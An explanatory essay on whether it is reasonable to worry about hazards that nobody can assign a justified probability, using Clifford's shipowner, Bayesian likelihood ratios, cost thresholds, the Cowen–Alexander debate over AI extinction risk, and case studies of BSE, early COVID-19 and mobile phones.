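# Is It Reasonable to Worry About a Hazard When Nobody Can Justify a Probability for It?

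## What is being claimed when nobody can justify a probability

A hazard is something that could cause serious harm, whether or not it ever does. Engineers, doctors and insurers handle most hazards by counting events, such as how many boilers of a given type burst in a year or how many patients react badly to a drug. For some hazards there is nothing to count, because the event has never happened, the system is new, or nobody can describe how the failure would come about. Anyone who offers a probability can then be accused of making it up. Philosophers, statisticians and safety engineers have long asked what a sensible person should do in this situation, since they could dismiss a real danger or give up money, effort and freedom to guard against one that isn't real.

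Artificial intelligence is a current case. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford agrees that nobody knows, and wonders what a sensible estimate would look like, since forecasters normally test their predictions by setting a deadline and waiting to see what happens. Even if Hinton is right that nobody can estimate the danger, it could still be large, small or nil.

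Someone who answers a worry with "nobody can put a number on that" might be making any of three claims:

- The worry is unproven: nobody can justify a probability for the hazard.
- The hazard is improbable.
- The hazard can be ignored.

People often confuse the claim that a hazard is improbable with the claims that nobody can justify a probability for it and that it isn't worth worrying about. A fire in a particular house this year is improbable, and insurers can justify the figure, but the owner still buys a smoke alarm. Nobody can justify a probability that the office kettle will break this month, but the office doesn't need one.

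Someone who says "nobody can justify a probability" and means it literally cannot consistently call the hazard improbable, because the claim covers low probabilities as well as high ones. To call it improbable, the speaker has to mean something weaker, such as "nobody has evidence about this particular case", and then bring in information from elsewhere. That information could be a base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen before anyone considers what is special about the present case. It could also be a search that found no signs of the hazard but probably would have if the hazard were real. Concluding that an improbable hazard can be ignored also requires facts about how bad the harm would be and what it would take to guard against it.

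Many dismissals leave out one set of facts or both. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, lists a "proof-seeking fallacy" among ten errors common in public debates on risk. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell complains in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he usually cannot tell whether they think there is no real risk or think people should ignore a real one. The difference matters because evidence about AI would answer only the first group.

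### Justified and true

A belief is justified when the person holding it has good enough reasons for it. Whether a belief is justified does not determine whether it is true, and the standard illustration of this is about a neglected hazard. The mathematician W. K. Clifford presented it to the Metaphysical Society, a Victorian debating club, in 1876 and published it in a different form the next year, according to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*.

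Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. The owner knows that it was not well built and has often needed repairs, and others have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, trusts in Providence, talks himself out of suspecting the builders, and watches it leave with a light heart. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford grants that the owner sincerely believed the ship was safe, but still condemns him because he had "no right to believe" this given what he knew about it.

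Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and makes this voyage and many more. He says the owner is exactly as guilty as before, and merely "not found out". Clifford held that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence, and William James published a well-known criticism of this view twenty years later. But one can reject Clifford's moral verdict and still accept that the owner had no better grounds for confidence in the story where the ship arrives.

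The same essay also contains an example of unjustified alarm, which people retell less often. On an island, a group of agitators accuses the followers of a minority religion of stealing children from their families. A commission investigates and finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained themselves. Clifford again varies the case by supposing that an even better inquiry later proves the accused guilty. The agitators could then truthfully say that they had been right all along, but they would still have had no business believing the accusation when they made it. Clifford's standard therefore applies to alarm as strictly as to complacency.

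Worries sort into four kinds on these lines.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The worry is justified** | A cook smells gas, and a fitter finds a leaking joint. | A doctor sends a patient with a new lump for a biopsy, and the lump is benign. |
| **The worry is unjustified** | A driver leaves the car at home because it is Friday the 13th, and the brake line happens to have corroded through. | A tenant fears poisoning from a new electricity meter because of an anonymous leaflet, and the meter is harmless. |

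A false alarm is action against a danger that is not real. The biopsy was a false alarm, but the doctor was right to order it. A missed danger is a failure to act against a real danger, and it can also happen to someone who reasoned well from the available evidence. The driver with the bad brakes was lucky. So a single outcome is poor evidence of whether someone judged well, and whether the harm happened neither refutes nor vindicates a past worry.

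### From unproven to improbable

A credence is how likely a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayes's rule describes how a credence should change with new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how probable the observation is if the hazard is real, divided by how probable it is if the hazard is not real. Then:

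odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures for Clifford's ship, that 1 in 10 ships of her age and build is unseaworthy, so the owner starts at odds of 1 to 9. He pays for a survey. Surveyors miss the rot in 1 in 5 unsound ships and pass every sound one. If the report comes back clean, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 1, and the odds fall to 1 to 45. The owner's credence that she is unseaworthy drops from 10% to about 2%, which gives him a reason to call the danger improbable.

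If he orders no survey, he also has no report of rot. But he would have had no report whether or not the ship was rotten, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his credence should stay at 10%. In both cases he can truthfully say that nobody has found anything wrong with her, but this is evidence that she is sound only if he ordered the survey. A lack of evidence counts against a danger only to the extent that someone looked in a way that would have found it.

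If nobody knows what share of such ships are unsound, a clean survey still divides the odds that this one is unsound by five, though the owner can't say what those odds are. Three clean surveys by people who make their mistakes independently would divide them by 125, which takes even a person who started at 50% to below 1%. A good enough search can make up for a missing base rate. An owner who has neither is back to trusting in Providence, because he has nothing to take him from "unproven" to "improbable".

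### From improbable to ignorable

How small does a probability have to be before it is safe to forget about? That depends on prices. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Without the precaution, a person with credence p in the hazard faces an expected loss of p × L. With it, the person pays C for certain. The precaution is worth its cost when p × L is greater than C, and dividing both sides by L gives the threshold probability:

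p* = C / L

A flood barrier that costs 1 million and would prevent a loss of 1,000 million is worth building if the probability of the flood is above 1 in 1,000. An adviser who puts it at 1 in 500 would call the flood improbable, as would most people, but should still recommend building because the expected loss is 2 million. An adviser who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should recommend keeping the money, since the expected loss is only 100,000. Two advisers who put it at 1% and 20% differ by a factor of twenty, but both should recommend building.

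In this formula, L is only the loss that the precaution would prevent, so if the barrier stops half of the damage, the threshold doubles to 1 in 500. C has to count everything that people give up, including benefits they would otherwise have had. The formula is crude in treating a loss twice as large as exactly twice as bad, which is doubtful when the loss would ruin somebody. If C is greater than L, p* is above 1 and no credence could justify the precaution. Somebody who wants to dismiss the worry can then say that the hazard "can be ignored" without showing that it is improbable.

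"Worry" is ambiguous. It can mean keeping a hazard in mind and noticing signs of it, investigating it, or taking burdensome precautions against it. These activities demand very different amounts of effort and resources, so each has its own threshold for being reasonable.

In the flood example, suppose a survey costing 10,000 would settle whether the site is in danger, and that if it is, the owner would build the barrier in time and be better off by 999 million. The survey is then worth paying for at any credence above roughly 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the threshold for the barrier. A clerk could also spend an hour on the old river records, at a cost of 100. Suppose that if the site is in danger, that hour has a 1 in 10 chance of prompting the survey. Ignoring the cost of surveys prompted when there is no danger, the hour is worth paying for at any credence above about 1 in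 a million. An owner whose credence is 1 in 20,000 should therefore have the records read and commission the survey but not build the barrier, so whether the danger is worth worrying about depends on which of these actions he is considering.

Clifford saw part of this. His shipowner protests that he is certain of the ship but still feels bound to have her examined, and Clifford agrees that certainty would not excuse him from looking. Clifford adds that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief, because acting and watching the results is one way to get that evidence.

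In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and because with stakes that high he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. Worry in this sense means attention and inquiry, and even a very low credence in extinction is enough to support it. Gowers also remarks that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the 0.1% reduction, and nobody has justified that figure or the probability of extinction it would reduce.

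However probable a hazard is, an investigation is worth doing only if it can find something out. Some people who seem to infer safety from ignorance are really making this point. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) group a set of sceptical arguments under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" and treat them all as one mistake. Some of the people they quote did make that mistake. But the computer scientist Michael Littman, whom they also quote, said in 2015 that raising awareness and scoping out possibilities was fine. He objected to designing specific safeguards for machines nobody yet understood, which he compared to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy rightly reply that AI systems are already in use and people can study them, and that reply has become stronger since.

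### Cowen and Alexander

In March 2023 two widely read bloggers argued about whether radical uncertainty is a reason to worry less. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, opened with Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argues that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also argues that people who reason about the future from a blank page will talk themselves into gloom, and get gloomier the longer they talk, because destruction is easier to describe than a good outcome. The word "boom" is enough for destruction, but a good outcome requires an account of how a great many institutions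 and habits will adjust to one another, which nobody can supply.

The psychological half of Cowen's argument is better than his critics tend to allow. If clever people would produce fluent stories of ruin about as readily in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio of such stories is close to 1, and by Bayes's rule hearing another should hardly change anyone's credence. But that leaves people with whatever credence they had before they heard the stories, and Cowen does not say what it should be, beyond calling extinction a "distant possibility" like every other future.

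The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that "it'll be fine" because "we have literally no idea how it could go". Alexander said he would stand by the criticism even if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened. Clifford makes the same point about the ship that turns out to be sound. Alexander considered three versions of Cowen's argument but did not find a strong one.

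The first relies on a base rate. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so the estimate should stay very low unless there is a strong argument to the contrary. Alexander asks the reader to picture a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, and its absence would reassure nobody. People can always propose a base rate. A hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have not killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one, and the earlier one was wiped out each time, which suggests about 100%. Alexander's circle calls trading such examples "reference class tennis".

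He is right that choosing one base rate over another requires an argument, but that does not make all choices equally bad. The list of inventions is long and well documented. No hominid species designed its successor, and "wiped out" only loosely describes what happened to several of them. Someone could defend using inventions as the reference class, perhaps because people build, test and sell AI systems. An opponent would reply that no earlier invention could pursue a plan of its own. That exchange would address whether AI is improbable as a cause of extinction, but Cowen's post does not contain it.

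In the second version, Cowen counts scenarios. He argues that things could go a hundred ways and extinction is one of them, so its chance is 1%. Alexander applies the same reasoning to his starship example. The aliens may be scientists, missionaries, long dead, in need of uranium, or on their way to colonise Venus, and adding enough of these possibilities brings the chance that they kill everyone below half a percent. He objects that nothing guarantees the scenarios are equally specific or equally likely.

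Even with a carefully made list, giving each outcome an equal chance makes the result depend on how the outcomes are divided, though the facts about the ship stay the same. If the two outcomes are "they kill us" and "they do not", the chance of death is 1 in 2. If we split "they do not" into 99 friendly stories, it falls to 1 in 100. If we instead split "they kill us" into 99 methods, it rises to 99 in 100. Equal chances make sense for a die because its faces are alike in every way that affects the roll, but nobody has a similar reason to treat stories about aliens or AI equally. And even if each specific scenario is unlikely, as Cowen says, the total risk can be large. If there were 200 routes to disaster, no two of which could happen together, and each had a 0.2% chance, the total would be 40%.

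Alexander makes the same mistake near the end of his reply, where he says that a person with total uncertainty about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. This is scenario counting with two scenarios. If bloxors might be greeblic, plooky or vornish, and can only be one of these, the rule gives each possibility 50%, for a total of 150%. Complete ignorance does not support 50% any better than 1%, and whether it calls for a number at all is a separate question.

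The third version is a rule that anything unproven gets a probability of zero. Alexander's example comes from the early weeks of the coronavirus. As he tells it, doctors found that nobody had studied whether the new virus passed between people, announced that there was "no evidence" that it did, and treated that as a reason to resist quarantine. Since nobody had done the study, the lack of evidence was equally probable whether or not the virus spread, so the likelihood ratio was 1. He allows that "no evidence" is sometimes a good reason for a low credence. If nobody has evidence that a certain drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because the base rate of things that cure cancer is low.

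Alexander is right about all three versions in the sense that none of them justifies inferring "improbable" from "unproven". His case for his own figure is weaker. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% and presses Cowen for a number, but the only support he gives for the 33% in this reply is that he has thought about the question a lot. A reader could accept everything he says about the fallacy and still hold that nobody has justified a probability.

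He also doesn't discuss the part of Cowen's post that might have made a fourth version. Cowen argues that the period of slow technical change and American dominance is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose; that AI offers immense benefits, including help with other dangers; and that holding back would give China the lead. Cowen supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some. On this view, a halt would have a very large C and prevent a smaller loss than its supporters suppose, so p* is high for a halt but low for safety research. This kind of premise could support the step to "can be ignored" without requiring extinction to be improbable.

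Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do fits badly with the rest of his post. If it is true, nobody can foresee the immense benefits either, or what a Chinese lead would mean. Cowen could answer that technology has a long record of doing more good than harm, but that is a base rate, and he would have to defend it against the comparison of AI to a successor species.

Cowen has since moved towards testing the worriers themselves. According to the description of a May 2023 podcast in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he asks them for a more convincing case. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he objects that they are not betting against the market, although someone who expects catastrophe could profit from the signs of deterioration that come first. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Cowen, 2026), he recommends spending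 5,000 or 10,000 a year on put options, which pay out when prices fall. He suspects that people who will not do this do not really believe what they say. He is answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely enrich the economy but fears a smaller chance that it kills everyone, and who sees no use for a short position in either case. Cowen replies that most bad scenarios pass through a stage where markets fall and money still buys things.

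Most people who say they are worried may not be sincere, and Clifford would have had some sympathy with that complaint, since he thought that a belief with no influence on conduct was hardly a belief. But buying puts is only one way to act on a fear. Gowers describes how Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, partly because he saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Even if every worrier were insincere, that would not be evidence about the hazard, just as the sincerity of Clifford's shipowner was not evidence about the condition of his ship.

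## Working out whether a lack of evidence counts against the danger

The surveyors in the shipowner example missed some rotten hulls but never condemned a sound one. Most real searches err in both directions, so judging one takes two figures. The detection probability is the chance that a search would have found signs of the hazard if the hazard were real. The false positive rate is the chance that the same search would turn up signs of a hazard that isn't there. If we write d for the first and f for the second, then for a search that finds nothing:

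likelihood ratio = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose someone has a credence of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) that a new food additive damages the liver, and trials of such additives have a 5% false positive rate. If a large trial with a 90% chance of detecting any damage finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so the odds fall to about 1 to 86 and the credence to about 1.2%. If a small trial with a 10% chance of detecting any damage finds nothing, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947, and the credence falls only to about 9.5%. A newspaper could truthfully report either result as "no evidence of liver damage".

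| Detection probability | Credence after finding nothing | Credence after finding signs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |

A search that gives little reassurance when it finds nothing also gives weak grounds for alarm when it finds something. Repeating a poor search helps if the errors are independent. Ten small trials of this kind that all found no harm would lower credence in the danger to about 6%. But if all ten stopped after a month and the damage takes a year to appear, none of them is evidence against the danger.

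The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is, taken literally, false whenever d is greater than f. If finding signs would have made someone more worried, finding none must make that person at least slightly less worried. In *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) asks how much less, using fossils as his main example. Suppose biologists want to know whether two living species share an ancestor. If the species do, and evolution was gradual, creatures intermediate between them must once have existed. If the species arose separately, there may or may not have been intermediates.

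Suppose, using invented numbers, that intermediates certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and had an even chance of existing if the species arose separately. Suppose also that if intermediates existed, there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone has found a fossil of one. A find is then twice as probable on common ancestry as on separate ancestry. Finding nothing has a probability of 99% on common ancestry and 99.5% on separate ancestry, so it counts only very slightly against common ancestry. If fossils were so plentiful that the 1 in 100 chance became 99 in 100, finding nothing would count against common ancestry by about 50 to 1.

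Sober's method compares how well two hypotheses predict the evidence. It does not require a starting credence, so it works even when nobody can justify one. In the same way, a clean survey divided the shipowner's odds by five, whatever they were beforehand.

### Small trials and incomplete records

Many medical trials have a low detection probability, because small trials are cheaper than large ones. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If one treatment had been better by an amount that mattered to patients, the trial would have had a 5% chance (d) of producing a statistically significant result. By convention, a significance test also has a 5% chance (f)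 of producing one when there is no difference, so "not significant" had a likelihood ratio of 1. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

The same mistake can hide a benefit. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, but when other researchers pooled the trials, they found that the treatment cut deaths by 22%. Doctors had taken years to recognize the benefit because most of the trials were too small to show it on their own.

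Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is "no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all. If there is, the next step is to look at the confidence interval, the range of effects that the data don't rule out, because it shows how large a danger the study could have missed. They listed several questions on which the public was hearing that evidence was lacking, including whether antimony in cot mattresses caused sudden infant deaths and whether people could catch a brain disease from cows. A British expert group investigated the mattress theory and rejected it in 1998. The cattle disease turned out to be a real danger seven months after the article appeared. Both outcomes fit Altman and Bland's argument, since they were objecting to people who treated open questions as settled.

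Logic textbooks class the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. The standard example is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue that this example is weak because nobody has a test that could detect ghosts and ghosts were improbable to begin with, not because of the argument's form. An argument of the same form, "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed", can be strong if the tests were good.

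Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use a staff picnic to explain when a lack of evidence is informative. You ask whether Smith is coming, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he's not. You learn nothing from this if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everyone has, Smith is coming. Between these extremes, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the share of people who have answered.

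They tested whether people reason like this by giving 72 undergraduates short arguments based on four kinds of record: a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. Some arguments relied on what the record stated and others on what it left out. Students found a positive statement more convincing than silence on every topic, but how much weight they gave to silence depended on the record. When the catalogue did not list a book as missing, they rated the conclusion that it was on the shelf at 6.2 out of 10 on average, but when it did not list the book as present, they rated the conclusion that it was missing at only 4.0. The students therefore treated silence as a matter of degree, but the experiment doesn't show that they got the degree right, because the researchers did not measure how complete they took each record to be.

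### British beef before March 1996

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. It had spread because farmers fed cattle on meal containing the remains of other cattle. People worried that eating beef might cause something like Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease that strikes about one person in a million each year.

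A working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this judgment was wrong. The working party relied heavily on scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any apparent harm to the people who ate them. That record was good evidence that scrapie was harmless to people, but it was evidence about BSE only if the two diseases behaved alike in humans, and nobody knew whether they did.

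Diseases of this family take years to cause symptoms. Kuru, which people in Papua New Guinea caught by eating dead relatives at funerals, sometimes appeared more than four decades after infection. In 1990 the government set up a unit in Edinburgh to watch for changes in the pattern of CJD. The unit was looking for the right thing, but the first people known to have caught the disease from cattle did not fall ill until 1994. Before then, even perfect monitoring of every hospital in Britain would have found no human cases, whether or not beef was dangerous, so the lack of human cases had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence either way.

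Officials spoke as though the lack of evidence that BSE could infect people showed that beef was safe. In May 1990, after a pet cat had died of a disease like BSE, the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, assured the public that British beef was safe for everyone to eat. The cat's death was evidence of danger, since it suggested that the disease could reach new species through food. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was no conceivable risk. By then doctors had reported CJD in two British teenagers, and the disease is almost unheard of at that age.

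Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, also signed public statements saying that beef was safe and endorsed advertisements that ran as late as that December. Farmers Weekly's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* reports his later evidence about them. He said that by "safe" he had meant "free from unacceptable risk or harm", and that he had never ruled out that BSE could pass to humans. He also had serious doubts at the time about whether the agriculture ministry was keeping infected material out of food, and few readers of the advertisements would have guessed any of this.

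On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that ten people had a new form of CJD, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely cause. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. The BSE Inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote. But it judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The government's policy was more careful than its message, and included a 1989 ban on putting cattle brain and spinal cord into human food. The overconfident message still did damage because, according to the inquiry, the government did not make the possible risk to humans clear to the people who had to enforce its precautions.

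### The new coronavirus in January 2020

Alexander's account of the early pandemic, in which nobody had studied whether the virus passed between people, is too simple. *COVID-19* (2020), a World Health Organization (WHO) notice of 12 January, describes a substantial search. Chinese authorities had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, tested every suspected case and reviewed earlier ones. They had also followed 763 close contacts, including health workers, without finding another infection, and had detected no new cases since 3 January. WHO reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission".

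Taken at face value, that was strong evidence. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports a preliminary estimate, presented to the committee on 23 January, that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. At that rate, 41 patients would infect roughly 57 to 103 people. If 57 infected people were among the contacts, and the follow-up had only a one-in-twenty chance of detecting each of them, it would still have had about a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

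The virus was nevertheless spreading, and there were signs of it to find. Qun Li and colleagues (2020), in *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia*, later concluded that close contacts had been infecting one another since the middle of December. They also counted seven health workers who fell ill between 1 and 11 January, although WHO stated on 12 January that no health workers were infected.

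So the follow-up was much worse than it looked, or its results did not all reach WHO. WHO (2020) announced on 9 January that investigators had made a preliminary identification of the virus by sequencing an isolate from a single patient, so the tools for detecting it were new. The typical patient in the notice of 12 January had a fever and damage to both lungs, and anyone looking for those signs would have missed mild infections. WHO was relaying what the Chinese authorities had told it, and did not say whether anyone had tested the 763 contacts or only watched them for symptoms. A WHO delegation visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, according to WHO's *Mission summary* (2020), and by the 22nd WHO was reporting evidence of spread between people.

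A careful reader on 12 January had other reasons not to be reassured by the lack of evidence. According to the notice, most of the patients had worked at or often visited one seafood market, so some had presumably caught the virus elsewhere. The notice also included the Chinese government's claim that there was no clear evidence of the virus spreading "easily", which is weaker than finding no evidence that it spread at all. The reader could also consider how often similar viruses had spread between people. On 14 January, WHO's technical lead told reporters that there may have been limited transmission within families, and that this would not be surprising given experience with SARS, MERS and other respiratory infections, according to WHO's timeline.

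Suppose that base rate justified an 80% credence that the virus was spreading between people, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the reader also allowed a 1 in 5 chance that the follow-up was useless or its results incomplete. Then silence had a probability of at least 20% even if the virus was spreading, so the odds could fall no lower than 0.8 to 1, a credence of about 44%. This floor would be the same with 763 contacts or 7,630, because it comes from doubt about the source.

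WHO's public messages were inconsistent. On the same day as the technical lead's remarks, it tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", as quoted by a Stack Exchange user in *When did the WHO decide there was evidence of human-to-human transmission*. Yet Reuters was reporting that WHO had warned hospitals about possible wider spread, according to KFF's *WHO Warns Of ‘Limited’ Human-To-Human Transmission Of New Coronavirus In China*. The lack of clear evidence was no reason to withhold that warning, which the hospitals needed.

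### Mobile phones and brain tumours

The lack of clear evidence that mobile phones cause brain tumours is a much stronger reason to doubt the danger. In 2011 WHO's cancer agency classed the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic". Part of the reason was Interphone, a study in 13 countries that asked people with and without brain tumours how much they had used their phones. The tenth of users who reported the most call time, at least 1,640 hours in total, had a 40% higher risk of glioma, the most common kind of malignant brain tumour. But regular users as a whole had a lower risk than non-users, and few people think that phones protect against brain tumours. Patients may misremember their phone use, especially if they suspect it made them ill, and healthy people who rarely use a phone may be less willing to take part.

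Cohort studies avoid the memory problem because they record phone use first and then wait to see who falls ill. Three large ones found no increase:

- Patrizia Frei and colleagues (2011), in *Use of mobile phones and risk of brain tumours*, followed 358,403 Danish subscribers. Men who had subscribed for 13 years or more had 1.03 times the usual rate of tumours of the brain and nervous system, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.27.
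- Joachim Schüz and colleagues (2022), in *Cellular Telephone Use and the Risk of Brain Tumors*, followed 776,156 British women for about 14 years, in which 3,268 developed brain tumours. Phone users had 0.97 times the rate of non-users, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.04.
- Maria Feychting and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, reported on COSMOS, which followed 264,574 people in five European countries for a median of seven years. The tenth who had talked most, for 1,908 hours or more, had 1.07 times the glioma rate of lighter users, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.86.

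WHO also commissioned a review of the human studies, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk in the general and working population*, by Ken Karipidis and colleagues (2024). They covered 63 articles and estimated that phone users had 1.01 times the glioma risk of non-users, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.13. They found no increase with longer use, and judged with moderate certainty that phones probably do not cause these tumours.

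Critics say the cohort studies tell us little about the heaviest users. The Danish researchers knew who had a subscription but not how much anyone talked, and they counted people with company phones as non-users. Many of the British women made few calls. COSMOS is better on this point, but its result for the heaviest users rests on few tumours, which is why the interval is so wide. By a rough calculation from that interval, the result counts by about 12 to 1 against heavy use doubling the risk of glioma, by about 2 to 1 against a 50% increase, and not at all against a 10% increase. Since roughly 6 adults in 100,000 develop a glioma each year, a 10% increase would mean less than one extra case a year per 100,000 heavy users.

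Researchers can also look for an effect in national cancer registries, which do not depend on anyone's memory or on who joins a study. If phones caused many tumours, the tumour rate should have risen as nearly everyone got a phone. Mark Little and colleagues (2012), in *Mobile phone use and glioma risk*, compared American glioma rates from 1992 to 2008 with the rates implied by earlier studies. The actual rates were too flat to fit the large risks that one Swedish group had reported, but they did not rule out Interphone's smaller increase among the heaviest users.

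Latency, the delay between exposure and disease, also affects how much a lack of evidence can show. Some cancers, such as those caused by asbestos, can appear thirty years or more after exposure, and mass use of mobile phones only began in the 1990s. The studies so far have a high chance of detecting a danger that shows within 15 years and almost no chance of detecting one that takes 40. Suppose someone began with a credence of 8% in a large, fast-acting danger and 2% in a slow one, and that the studies had a 95% chance of detecting the fast one. Ignoring false positives, finding nothing lowers the total from 10% to about 2.6%, most of which is for the slow danger. The studies can't exclude a slow danger, but its credence stays close to 2%, because nearly all the credence lost by the fast danger goes to there being no danger.

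Animal experiments are harder to set aside. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Meike Mevissen and colleagues, 2025), another review that WHO commissioned, found evidence that radio waves increase cancer in laboratory animals, with the strongest evidence for gliomas and a rare heart tumour. The main experiments exposed rats' whole bodies for many hours a day, at levels higher than most phone users receive. These results are a reason to keep following heavy users, but direct evidence from more than a million people is a better guide to the effects of ordinary phone use. A large increase in brain tumours from ordinary use is improbable, and in this case the lack of evidence for one is a good reason to think so.

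### Questions to ask when someone reports "no evidence"

- Who looked? It matters whether they would have recognised the signs, and whether they were free and willing to report them.
- How did they look? A search for severe cases can miss mild ones, and a search among light users can miss what happens to heavy ones.
- For how long did they look, compared with the time the harm would take to appear?
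- What would they have seen if the danger were real? The best answer is a number, such as how many extra cases the search should have turned up and how small an increase it could have missed.

The last question is about the detection probability. If the people offering reassurance have no idea how likely they were to find the danger if it existed, their finding nothing is no reason for anyone else to worry less.

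## Setting an upper limit from a record without accidents

Clifford's shipowner reassured himself partly by recalling that his ship had come home from every voyage so far. This was evidence that the ship was sound, since a rotten ship might have sunk on any of those voyages. He could have worked out how strong the evidence was without knowing what share of such ships are unsound.

Suppose the ship has made 50 voyages, and call the chance that she sinks on any one of them p. The chance that she survives all 50 is (1 − p)^50. If p were 20%, that would be about 1 in 70,000, so the record all but excludes such a high figure. If p were 1%, she would have a 61% chance of surviving them all, and her record would surprise nobody. Somewhere in between, a clean record becomes too much of a fluke to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so for n trials without an accident the upper limit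 is the p that solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 50 voyages this gives 5.8%. There is also a shortcut. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from the new keyhole operations to use it, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. If a surgeon has done 100 operations without a death or complication, the upper limit on the risk is about 3%, which would still allow 30 such events in the next thousand operations.

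The "95% confidence" that goes with this limit means that any p above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that p is below the limit, but that probability also depends on which values of p were credible before the first trial.

The limit is also not an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a dye for X-ray scans that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 people and see no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye, but this doesn't mean that the new dye is twelve times as dangerous. Someone who first expected it to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that it was no more than five times as risky, should now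 put the chance of a reaction in the next patient at about 0.02%.

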